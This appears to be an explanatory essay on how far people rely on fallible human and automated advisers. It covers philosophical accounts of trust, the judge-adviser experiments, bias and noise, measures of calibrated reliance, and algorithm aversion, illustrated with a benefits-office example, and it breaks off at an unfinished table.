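# Relying on Fallible People and Machines: Trust, Deference and Institutional Checks

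## Trust, reliance and deference, and how people and machines err

Doctors, judges and officials make decisions about other people, and for several decades written rules and statistical formulas have taken over part of that work. Machine-learning systems, which learn from past cases how to score new ones, now do some of it too, as do chatbots. All these people and tools make mistakes, and several disciplines study how far to rely on them anyway. Philosophers ask what trust is and when one person may accept another's judgement without checking it. Psychologists test how people use advice, and lawyers and public administrators design procedures, such as appeals, for dealing with wrong decisions.

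Three offices might handle a claim for disability benefit in different ways. In the first, an official reads the form and the medical letters and decides. In the second, a scoring system adds up points for the answers on the form and pays every claim above a threshold, with no official involved. In the third, an official decides with the score on her screen. The decision-maker is the person, body, rule or computer system whose output settles the case or strongly shapes the result. In the first office this is the official, and in the second it is the scoring system. In the third office the system is an adviser, a human or automated source of a recommendation that someone else may accept or reject. The claimant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about.

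These words name roles, and both people and machines can fill the first two. A doctor who sends the official a written recommendation is an adviser, and so is the scoring system. Roles can also change in practice. If the official has forty files to clear before lunch and signs whatever the score suggests, the scoring system has become a decision-maker, even if its formal role is different.

### Trust, reliance and deference

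Trust is the attitude of accepting vulnerability to a person or machine because one expects them to perform well or act rightly. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on another's output, with or without trust. Deference is adopting another's judgement because it is theirs, rather than because one has checked the reasons for it.

The official in the third office shows that trust, reliance and deference can occur separately. She may think the scoring system excellent and still work through every file alone, because she likes the work or because the rules require it. She may think it shoddy and follow it anyway, because her manager counts how often she departs from it. Or she may follow it only after checking where each point came from and finding it justified, in which case she acts on the recommendation without deferring to it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026),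 a review of experiments on people who make decisions with the help of AI, also separates trust from reliance. It describes trust as a subjective impression and reliance as something an observer can record, and notes that a person may have to rely on a system that she does not much trust. It adds that, on recent evidence, measurements of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A questionnaire in which staff call a system trustworthy is therefore poor evidence of how they use it. The claimant, unlike the official, relies on the office because there is no other, and nobody asked him whether he accepted the risk.

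In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier led moral philosophers to ask what trust adds to reliance. She imagined a local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves. The customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They count on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits and on the new security guards to deter poisoners, but this is reliance without trust. Baier proposed that trusting people means relying on their good will towards us, rather than on their habits, fear or self-interest. As a first approximation, she defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

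The difference between trust and reliance shows when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. Baier observed that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. People who trust, by contrast, can be betrayed "or at least" let down. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that later philosophers mostly dropped the idea of being let down and came to treat every breach of trust as a betrayal. The idea is worth keeping for public offices. An official who carelessly loses a claimant's file has hardly betrayed him, but she has let him down, which gives him a grievance that Kant's neighbours would not have had.

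Baier also treated trust as a three-place relation, in which one person trusts another *with* something and leaves the other some discretion in looking after it. Good will is therefore not enough to make someone trustworthy. In her example, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better purple and paints it. He means well but acts in an untrustworthy way, because nobody entrusted him with decorating the nursery.

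### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Kant's neighbours relied on his daily walk to tell the time, as they would have relied on a clock. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine the way they trust a person.

Baier's account seems to rule out trusting a scoring system, since such a system bears nobody good or ill will. Related accounts point the same way. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) discusses Baier alongside Karen Jones, for whom trust includes confidently expecting that the other person will be moved by the thought that one is counting on her, and Russell Hardin, for whom it includes believing that the other has made one's interests part of her own. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that AI systems lack the emotions that one family of theories requires and cannot bear the responsibility that another requires. They do satisfy what he calls the rational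 account of trust, but he argues that this account describes a form of reliance, not trust. On this side of the dispute, talk of trusting an AI tool is metaphorical. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* interprets it as trust in the people who design or use the tool, because they carry the moral responsibility.

The case that machines can be trusted begins with how people talk. A driver says that she trusts her own well-maintained car and distrusts her neighbour's, which has not passed a safety test in years. *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to critics, counts it against a theory if the theory implies that all such speakers are mistaken. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp's account avoids this implication. According to *Beyond the algorithm*, they take trustworthiness to be a disposition to meet one's obligations, and they derive a machine's obligations from its functions: what its designers meant it to do, and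 what it has a history of doing successfully. On this view, good will strengthens trustworthiness but is not necessary for it. C. Thi Nguyen instead explains trust by the truster's state of mind. He proposes that to trust something is to take an unquestioning attitude towards it and stop wondering whether it will do its job. *Contextual Trust* (2023) considers this the most natural explanation of trust in impersonal things, but says that the attitude alone leaves out the feeling that often comes with trust.

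The appeal to ordinary speech is weaker than it looks, because people also say that they trust the ice on a pond, and nobody concludes that the ice has obligations. The account based on functions is stronger, because it distinguishes a scoring system that fails at its job from a pond that thaws. But somebody gave the system that job, and a claimant refused because of a faulty formula will complain to the agency that chose it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports that most current research on trust in technology covers both how the technology functions and the competence and integrity of the people behind it. It seems right to separate the two. One can expect a machine to perform well and be vulnerable if it does not, which is enough for trust in the broad sense defined above, but the further demand to act rightly falls on people. Even human decision-makers are not always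 trusted in Baier's richer sense, since a claimant may count only on an official's fear of an audit.

*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) notes that some philosophers connect trust with not monitoring the trusted person, while the theory of trust by Mayer and colleagues explicitly separates the two. If these philosophers are right, a hospital that audits its surgeons has to that extent stopped trusting them, whereas on Mayer's theory it can audit them and still trust them.

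### The judge-adviser experiment

Psychologists measure how much people rely on advice using a set-up called the judge-adviser system. A participant, called the judge, answers a question alone, then sees the advice and gives a final answer. Suppose an official estimates from the file that a claimant can walk 40 metres without stopping, the adviser's estimate is 100, and the official settles on 70. She has moved 30 of the 60 metres between her first estimate and the adviser's, so the advice had a weight of one half. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it fully. For yes-or-no questions, researchers count how often participants switch their answers.

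When an official's final answer matches a scoring system's advice, she may have followed the advice, or she may have already thought the same. Researchers can tell which by recording her answer before she sees the advice. If they also know the correct answer, they can distinguish over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which means rejecting right advice. Researchers can also present the same advice as coming from "a doctor" or "an algorithm" to see whether the label alone makes a difference.

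The design makes the studies less realistic. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics. Twenty used a multi-step procedure and only four showed the advice from the start (some did both). Participants were novices in twenty of the 22 studies. The official in the third benefits office is a professional, and she sees the score when she opens the file, so she may never form a first answer of her own.

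### Bias, noise and correlated error

People and machines can make the same kinds of errors, though in different proportions. Suppose a claimant is entitled to £100 a week, and four assessors judge his case separately. Bias is the average of their errors. Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, usually measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a judgement from the group's average.

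| Office | Four awards for the same claim (£) | Bias (£) | Noise (£) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 80, 120, 120 | 0 | 20 | 400 |
| B | 80, 80, 80, 80 | −20 | 0 | 400 |
| C | 70, 70, 110, 110 | −10 | 20 | 500 |

The last column shows the average of the squared errors, which always equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this equation trivial and extremely important in an interview, Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*. By this measure, Office A, which is right on average, is as inaccurate as Office B, which is always wrong. Office A's correct average also doesn't help the claimants it underpays, because the overpayments go to other people.

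Kahneman said in the same interview that one can recognise bias in a single decision, as when an employer turns a woman down because she is a woman, but that noise exists only in the statistics. A claimant who receives £80 from Office A cannot know that the official at the next desk would have given him £120. An organisation can detect such differences with a noise audit. It gives the same realistic case to employees who do interchangeable work, asks each for a precise figure, and looks at how much the figures vary. The audit doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer, which in many offices nobody does.

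The best-known audit took place in an insurance company, and Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made it a central example of their book *Noise* (2021). According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), the three asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected between expert judgements, and the median answer was 10 per cent. In the audit, the median difference between two underwriters pricing an identical policy was 55 per cent. For claims adjusters, who decide what to pay out, it was 43 per cent. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem* illustrates the underwriters' gap with premiums of $9,500 and $16,700, which differ by $7,200, or 55 per cent of their average. These figures come from one firm, and this kind of audit cannot detect bias, because all the underwriters could be pricing too high. Large differences also occur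 outside insurance. In a study of judges cited in Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years.

The book divides noise by source. Some officials are more generous overall than others (level noise). Some are strict about back pain and lenient about depression, while others are the reverse (pattern noise). The same official may also judge the same file differently on different days (occasion noise).

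Averaging independent judgements reduces noise by the square root of their number, so the average of four has half the noise of one. Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) reproduces a conversation in which Kahneman gave the example of Google, which has at least four people assess each job candidate separately. He also said that averaging twelve underwriters' judgements would eliminate the noise and leave the bias, though about 29 per cent of the noise would remain.

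Averaging also fails when errors are correlated, that is, when several decision-makers share a mistake or one mistake recurs across many cases. Suppose three reviewers are each wrong about one claim in ten, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8 per cent of cases. If all three learned from the same defective manual and make mistakes on the same claims, the majority is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, as often as a single reviewer would be, though the process looks more careful.

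A fixed rule has no noise, because the same inputs always produce the same output. Its inputs may still be noisy if two clerks fill in the form differently. A chatbot is not a fixed rule in this sense, since it can answer the same question in two ways. Kahneman credited the Apgar score, a short checklist for the health of newborn babies, with removing noise among physicians almost perfectly. But a fixed rule also repeats any mistake it contains in every case the mistake affects. Suppose the benefit guidance contains an awkward clause that affects 1,000 claims, and anyone who reads it has a one in ten chance of misreading it. If a hundred officials handle ten of these claims each, about ten officials will get the clause wrong, and about 100 claimants will suffer. If one programmer reads the clause and writes it into a scoring system, there is a one in ten chance that all 1,000 claimants suffer;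 otherwise none do.

The expected number of wrong decisions is 100 either way. The officials are certain to make mistakes, but these are easy to notice because claimants with the same condition get different answers and somebody compares their letters. The rule probably contains no mistake, but if it does, the letters all agree and so appear correct. Once someone finds the rule's mistake, though, a single correction fixes all later cases, whereas the ten officials have to be corrected separately.

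### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' forecasts with predictions from equations, on such matters as success in training, parole violations and recovery from psychosis. He counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly they were selected. In all but one, the equation did about as well as the clinician or better.

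Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), distinguished two ways of making predictions from data about a person, which may include interviewers' ratings and test results. In the clinical method, a human being combines the data by informal reflection, sometimes after talking with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a formula or other fixed procedure combines them. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled the results of many studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10 per cent more accurate on average. It was substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinical prediction was substantially more accurate in only 6 to 16 per cent.

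In roughly half the studies neither side won by much, so the popular summary that formulas beat experts overstates the results. It would be fairer to say that experts seldom beat formulas. That may be enough reason for an institution to use a formula, since one that only matches the experts usually costs less and treats like cases alike. The reason experts seldom win seems to be that people, though good at collecting information, combine it inconsistently. An interviewer notices things that no form asks about, but she weighs them differently from one file to the next, which adds noise to her judgments. A formula, however, cannot respond to a fact that nobody entered, and Meehl himself allowed that a clinician who knows a patient has a broken leg may overrule a forecast that the patient will go out tonight.

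That research is dated in one respect, because its formulas were mostly simple sums of a few measurements. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025), by a team led from Microsoft, compares physicians with more recent technology. The team turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which the diagnostician has to ask questions and order tests one step at a time. A system built around OpenAI's o3 model reached the right diagnosis in 80 per cent of cases, while practising generalist physicians averaged 20 per cent. However, the physicians worked without search engines or other online sources, and the journal picks its cases for being hard, so the gap does not carry over to ordinary general practice.

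In the same year, doctors instead outperformed AI on a different medical task. Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam*, gave 50 difficult scans to radiologists, trainees and leading AI models of the time. The radiologists diagnosed 83 per cent correctly, the trainees 45 per cent and the best model, GPT-5, 30 per cent. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, and the scores will have changed. But nobody could have predicted one study's result from the other's, even though both concern diagnosis. A benefits office that wanted to know whether its scoring system outperforms its officials would therefore have to test both on its own claims.

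## What calibrated reliance is and how it is measured

Suppose the benefits office runs that test and finds that its officials decide 70 per cent of claims correctly and its scoring system 80 per cent. The office then knows that the system is better on average. But an official who thinks a claim is good, and sees a recommendation to refuse it, still has to decide whether to believe the system or her own judgement. She needs calibrated reliance, which is reliance that rises and falls with how likely the adviser is to be right. Researchers have proposed several accounts of what this requires of her, and they still measure it in different ways.

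### Misuse and disuse

Much of the early work concerned pilots, ships' crews and factory operators who supervised automatic equipment. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), defined misuse as relying on automation too much, so that people fail to monitor it or make biased decisions, and disuse as neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See give an example of each in *Trust in automation* (2004). The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined their potential benefits.

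Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers overlook how rare the condition is when they choose between too many alarms and too many missed cases. Suppose 10 of 10,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and an alarm flags nine of those 10 along with 2 per cent of the honest claims. It would flag about 200 honest claims and nine fraudulent ones, so only about 4 per cent of its alarms would be genuine. Officials who learn to ignore the alarm will be right nearly every time they do so, though they will let nine frauds through. They are not necessarily being stubborn, and telling them to trust the alarm more would be poor advice.

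Parasuraman and Riley also used the word "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who work with the machine. The operator's job then becomes whatever the automation doesn't do. They argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so the person who relies badly on a system is not always to blame.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

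Lee and See attributed misuse and disuse of automation partly to trust that does not match what the automation can do. They described the match between trust and capability in three ways.

Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's capability. If the scoring system is right on 80 claims in 100, an official who expects it to be right on 95 overtrusts it, and one who expects 60 distrusts it.

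Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An official might expect her office's three systems to be right on 75, 78 and 81 per cent of claims, when they are actually right on 60, 80 and 95 per cent. Her expectations are almost exactly correct on average, but she hardly distinguishes the poor system from the excellent one.

Specificity is the degree to which trust applies to a particular part of a system or a particular time. An official shows functional specificity if she trusts the system's score for walking difficulties but doubts its score for depression, because she knows it handles depression badly. She shows temporal specificity if she stops trusting the system when the benefit rules change and trusts it again once the programmers have updated it.

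This applies equally to human advisers. A consultant's letter may be excellent on the state of a claimant's heart but of little value on whether he can hold down a job, and the consultant may write worse letters at the end of a night shift.

How much people trust is a poor guide to how well they calibrate their trust. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues (1993) in which participants had to detect failures of automation whose reliability stayed constant. Participants who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4 per cent of the failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using.

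Trust also predicts behaviour only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' answers to a questionnaire about trusting an AI system with how often they followed its advice. Their answers accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed the advice.

### Average reliability and single cases

An official whose trust matches the system's average reliability expects it to be wrong on 20 claims in 100, but she may not know which 20. Much recent research sets a more demanding target, accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this as one common definition of "appropriate reliance", but notes that the literature has not defined the term well. It adds that explanations of an AI system's advice have rarely helped people reach this target,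 though many researchers hoped they would.

Whether the target is sensible depends on the kind of errors the adviser makes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish random errors, which follow no detectable pattern, from systematic ones. If all the errors are random, a person who wants the most right answers should always follow an adviser who is better than she is on average, and never follow one who is worse. They cite earlier researchers who concluded that a person who is right half the time should always rely on automation that is right 99 per cent of the time. Judging advice case by case is worth the effort only if some errors are systematic, for example because the scoring system goes wrong whenever a claimant has two conditions.

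The same error can be random to one person and systematic to another. A new official sees only that the system is sometimes wrong, but a colleague who has noticed that it has trouble with double conditions can predict many of its mistakes.

### Two measures and a hundred claims

To measure how well people sort advice, Schemmer and colleagues use the judge-adviser procedure. They leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether a participant who sticks to that answer is relying on the advice or on herself. They also think it matters ethically whether bad advice led a competent person astray or she would have gone wrong anyway. The remaining cases yield two measures:

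- *r* (relative AI reliance) is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right advice, out of those in which she was wrong at first and the advice was right.
- *s* (relative self-reliance) is the share in which she keeps her own answer, out of those in which she was right at first and the advice was wrong.

Nothing in either measure requires the adviser to be a machine, and researchers could calculate both for an official who reads doctors' letters.

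Suppose an official can grant or refuse each of 100 claims. She would get 70 right on her own, a scoring system would get 80 right, and their errors are independent.

| Official's first answer | System's advice | Claims | Official's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | Right |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | Right if she switches |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | Right if she resists |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Wrong |

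Each claim has only two possible answers, so when the official and the system are both wrong, they agree. The table is based on the assumption that she keeps her answer on those six claims. Her final score is then 56 + 24*r* + 14*s*. If she always follows the system, *r* is 1, *s* is 0 and she scores 80. If she followed it only when it was right, *r* and *s* would both be 1 and she would score 94. If she switches to right advice three times in four (*r* = 0.75) and resists wrong advice half the time (*s* = 0.5), she scores 56 + 18 + 7 = 81.

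Her deliberation has thus gained one claim in a hundred over following the system blindly. An official does better than blind following only if 24*r* + 14*s* exceeds 24, which means that *s* must exceed 12/7 × (1 − *r*). She must resist about 17 per cent of the wrong advice if *r* is 0.9, 43 per cent if it is 0.75, and 86 per cent if it is 0.5. If *r* is below about 0.42, she cannot do better than blind following even if she resists all the wrong advice.

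An official can have some ability to tell right advice from wrong and still fail to meet these conditions. Suppose another official switches to right advice in 15 of the 24 claims and resists wrong advice in eight of the 14. She follows right advice 63 per cent of the time and wrong advice 43 per cent, so she has some ability to tell them apart. Her score is 56 + 15 + 8 = 79, but she would have scored 56 + 24 = 80 by always following the system. The system is right in 24 of their 38 disagreements, and her ability is too slight to make up for that.

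The example also assumes that the official's errors are independent of the system's. If their errors are correlated, she can correct fewer of the system's mistakes. At the extreme, she is right only on claims that the system also gets right. Both are then right on 70 claims, the system alone is right on 10, and both are wrong on 20. Perfect sorting now gets 80 claims right, the same as always following the system, so every time she departs from its advice she makes the result worse. An office that wants its officials to catch the system's mistakes should therefore measure how often an official is right when the system is wrong, which cannot be worked out from their separate accuracy rates.

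### A benchmark without hindsight

It may be too much to ask an official to accept every correct recommendation from the system and reject every wrong one, because the file, the score and her own opinion may not reveal which are wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance fails to distinguish two problems. A person may misjudge how often the AI is right, or she may fail to use the available information to tell one case from another.

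They point out a resulting contradiction. When a person with AI advice does worse than the AI alone, it looks as if she relied on it too little. Yet by the usual definition, researchers often find that she relied on it too much, because most of her errors came from accepting wrong advice. The official who scored 79 is an example. Of her 21 errors, nine came from rejecting right advice and 12 from ending up with the system's wrong answer, counting the six claims on which both were wrong from the start. The usual diagnosis would be over-reliance, though she would have scored higher by following the system every time.

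Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she adopts the AI's answer. They compare her with an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how often the person and the AI are each right in each kind of case, and picks the answer with the better expected result. The baseline of their scale is the score from always following the AI or never following it, whichever is higher. The benchmark is the score the rational decision-maker would get.

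Suppose that 24 of the 38 disagreements concern physical conditions, and that the system is right in 20 of these and the official in four. The other 14 concern mental health, where the system is right in four and the official in 10. Nothing else in the files helps to tell who is right. The rational policy is to follow the system on physical conditions and keep one's own answer on mental health, which scores 56 + 20 + 10 = 86. The baseline is 80, so good judgement can add at most six claims. Only someone who already knew the answers could reach the 94 of perfect sorting. Judged in hindsight, even the rational decision-maker over-relies on the system four times and under-relies on it four times.

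The official who scored 81 followed the system in 25 disagreements, one more than the rational policy requires. If she had followed it just as often but chosen the best 25 claims for doing so, she would have scored about 85.6 on average. Guo and colleagues call the difference between 86 and 85.6 the *reliance loss*, here 0.4 of a claim, and the difference between 85.6 and her actual score the *discrimination loss*, here 4.6 claims. They divide both by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is six claims in this case, so that experiments can be compared. Telling her that the system does badly on mental health could gain her nearly five claims, while telling her to trust it a little less would achieve almost nothing.

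Guo and colleagues found much the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which participants answered law school admission test questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly, and most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained very little from considering the participants' opinions as well, so an experiment like that cannot show whether people are able to improve on an AI's advice.

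The benchmark is hard to estimate when no two cases share the same facts, as with written reviews. Guo and colleagues mainly used an upper estimate, which treats each observed outcome as if the decision-maker could have predicted it. This estimate includes some hindsight, so it may exaggerate the discrimination loss. They also grouped similar cases to get a more cautious estimate, and report that their conclusions held.

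### Three ways of scoring the same behaviour

In an April 2026 review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance. Ten studies used what the reviewers call the traditional view, which is based only on whether the advice and the final answer were right. Ten used Schemmer's view, which also takes into account the person's first answer. Two used the "dominance" view of Cabitza and colleagues, which is based on whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm.

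The choice of measure changes the figures considerably. On the traditional view, the official who scored 81 accepted right advice in 74 cases out of 80, or 93 per cent, and rejected wrong advice in seven out of 20, or 35 per cent. On Schemmer's measures, the same behaviour scores 75 and 50 per cent. The traditional view counts 56 claims where she had already reached the right answer as accepting right advice, and six where the advice only confirmed her mistake as failing to reject wrong advice.

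The studies measure reliance so differently that the review's tally of interventions is hard to interpret. Raees and Papangelis use "interventions" to mean explanations, warnings and other changes to how people receive advice. Seven studies reported a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five a negative effect and six no clear effect. Second opinions helped, as did "cognitive forcing", or making people think before they accept advice, for instance by asking for their own answer first. Neither showing people the AI's uncertainty nor giving them several kinds of explanation made a difference. In about 45 per cent of the studies, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven studies used a simulated AI. Thirteen measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance, so the literature contains more evidence about people who accept too much advice than about people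 who accept too little.

A positive effect can also be misleading. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) separates how much people rely on advice from how well they do so, and shows that accuracy can rise merely because people follow more of it. An official who tosses a coin at each disagreement would score 75 on the hundred claims. If a redesigned screen led her to follow the system every time, she would score 80 without getting any better at recognising a mistake. The improvement would disappear if the system got worse.

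Something similar seems to have happened in an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Adding explanations to the AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often participants followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

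Schemmer's two measures can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples switched to right advice more often than those who saw only which features had mattered, but they resisted wrong advice less often than those who saw no explanation. The size of both effects is very uncertain. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on the mix of cases. Among the hundred claims, a rise of 0.1 in *r* adds 2.4 right answers, enough to offset a fall in *s* of up to 0.17. With a weaker adviser or a stronger official, the same changes could lose more right answers than they add.

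Asking people for a first answer is unlike much ordinary work. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may also anchor on that answer, which would make them look more self-reliant than they usually are. Since the request is itself a form of cognitive forcing, the usual procedure for measuring reliance may change the behaviour that researchers want to measure.

### Unequal costs and unknown answers

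So far every error has counted the same, but wrongly refusing a disabled person the money he lives on is usually worse than paying somebody who doesn't qualify. Suppose it is five times as bad, and that the system's recommendations to refuse are right 80 per cent of the time. The expected harm is 0.2 × 5 = 1 if the official follows such a recommendation and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 if she pays anyway. She should therefore pay, even though the system is probably right. She should follow a recommendation to refuse only when it is more than 83 per cent likely to be right.

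This official's reliance is well calibrated, because she knows how reliable the system is and would follow it if it were somewhat more reliable. A researcher who counted errors would nonetheless conclude that she under-relies on it four times out of five. The point at which she starts to follow the system depends on the stakes. Guo and colleagues can accommodate this because they score decisions by their payoffs, not by the number of right answers. Somebody still has to decide that a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful payment, and an experiment on reliance cannot settle that.

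Costs are also a reason to separate the estimate from the decision. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, participants estimated how likely a defendant was to be re-arrested and also predicted whether he would be. Their probability estimates did not correspond consistently to their yes-or-no answers, and Guo and colleagues found that they performed better on the probabilities. An office could ask its officials how likely a claimant is to qualify, and set the threshold for payment itself.

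All the measures, including those based on payoffs, require someone to know the right answer, and a benefits office often never learns it. If a claimant accepts a wrongful refusal, the mistake goes unrecorded, and a claimant paid in error has little reason to report it. Appeals reveal some wrongful refusals but hardly any wrongful payments, so on their own they give a biased measure of the system's errors. The office could mix in test claims that a panel of experienced assessors had already decided, but this would measure agreement with the panel, and any mistakes the panel and the system shared would count as correct answers.

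Without a record of right and wrong answers, people must judge an adviser on other grounds. Lee and See list three kinds of information that can support trust in automation: its performance, how it works, and the purpose its designers built it for. They relate these to ability, integrity and benevolence in people. They note that someone who understands the process can estimate performance from it. An official who learns that a scoring system was designed for physical injuries has a reason to doubt its scores for depression, even if nobody has counted its errors. Information about process or purpose is weaker evidence than a track record, because a method that sounds sensible can still give bad results.

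Some questions have no agreed right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly studied tasks with a fixed answer, and that much of what generative AI produces is for tasks without one. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which examines how people choose between AI advisers, makes the same point about personal and moral advice. It cites earlier findings that AI advice can sway people's moral judgements even when the advice is inconsistent, and that people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely once they agree with its conclusion. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague for padding his expenses cannot work out her *r* and *s*, but she can ask again in different words. If the answer changes though the facts have not, she has no good reason to adopt either answer just because the chatbot gave it. She can also consider its reasons and act on those she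 finds convincing, but then she is no longer deferring to it.

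## Whether people prefer human or machine judgement

An official may treat a recommendation differently depending on whether it comes from a scoring system or a colleague. Two much-cited sets of experiments seem to contradict each other. In one, people abandoned a statistical model after watching it make forecasts. In the other, they gave advice more weight when they believed an algorithm had produced it.

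### Aversion, appreciation and mistakes

Algorithm aversion means giving a machine's judgement less weight than the same judgement from a person, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more. "Algorithm" here means any set procedure for working out an answer, from a points-based scoring table to a machine-learning model.

Neither term implies a mistake. Suppose the official moves halfway towards a colleague's estimate of how far a claimant can walk, but only a third of the way towards the system's. She is averse to the algorithm in this sense. If the colleague estimates distances better than the system, her aversion is justified. If the two are equally accurate, she must be giving the colleague too much weight or the system too little, and nobody can tell which without knowing how accurate her own estimates are.

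People may also prefer a human for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A claimant may want someone to hear him out, think a human decision fairer, or expect to follow a person's reasoning more easily. An experiment that counts forecasting errors can measure any accuracy he loses by choosing a human, but it cannot show that he is wrong to want these things.

### Watching a model make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used the term more narrowly, to mean choosing a human forecaster over a better algorithm. In the first of their five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They had to forecast the class percentile of real past students from eight facts about each student, such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

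The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups first went through 15 students and learned each student's true result. One saw how accurate its own forecasts were, another saw how accurate the model's were, and the third saw both. The fourth group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

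Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 using the model's forecasts and $1.38 using their own. Yet those who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Seeing their own forecasts go wrong did not make participants less likely to choose them.

The same thing happened when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It also happened when the human forecaster was a stranger instead of the participant. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the human and the model make forecasts, and the model did better for 610 of them. In three of the four studies that varied what participants saw, even people who had seen the model do better were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen its forecasts. In the other study, the difference was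 in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

Participants who watched the model also reported less confidence in it, but that was partly a sensible correction. In the largest study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six. People who had seen only the model's forecasts expected 15, which was still too high but much closer. They expected only nine exact answers from themselves, so they had good reason to bet on the model. Among all the people in this study who thought the model more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55 per cent of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63 per cent of those who had not. People therefore erred more in failing to act on their beliefs than in the beliefs themselves.

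Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Part of the difference may be leniency towards oneself. In the first study, people who had seen only the model's forecasts had less confidence in the model than people who had seen no forecasts, by 0.55 points on a five-point scale. People who had seen only their own forecasts had just 0.23 points less confidence in themselves. When the human forecaster was a stranger, the gaps were 0.44 points for the model and 0.32 for the human, so people judged the two more evenly, though they still turned away from the model.

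Participants also believed that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. If that were true, people's past errors would be less useful for predicting their future ones, and it would make sense to forgive them. But in the study where everyone saw both forecasters, the participants' own average error fell only from 29.1 percentiles in the practice round to 28.6 in the paid round, while the model's stayed at 22.6.

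### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used the judge-adviser procedure and varied only the description of where the advice came from. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. Some read that this was the average of earlier participants' guesses, while the others read that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. Both descriptions were true, because taking an average is a simple algorithm.

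The table shows how much weight, from 0 to 1, participants gave the advice.

| Task | Advice labelled as an algorithm's | Advice labelled as human |
|---|---|---|
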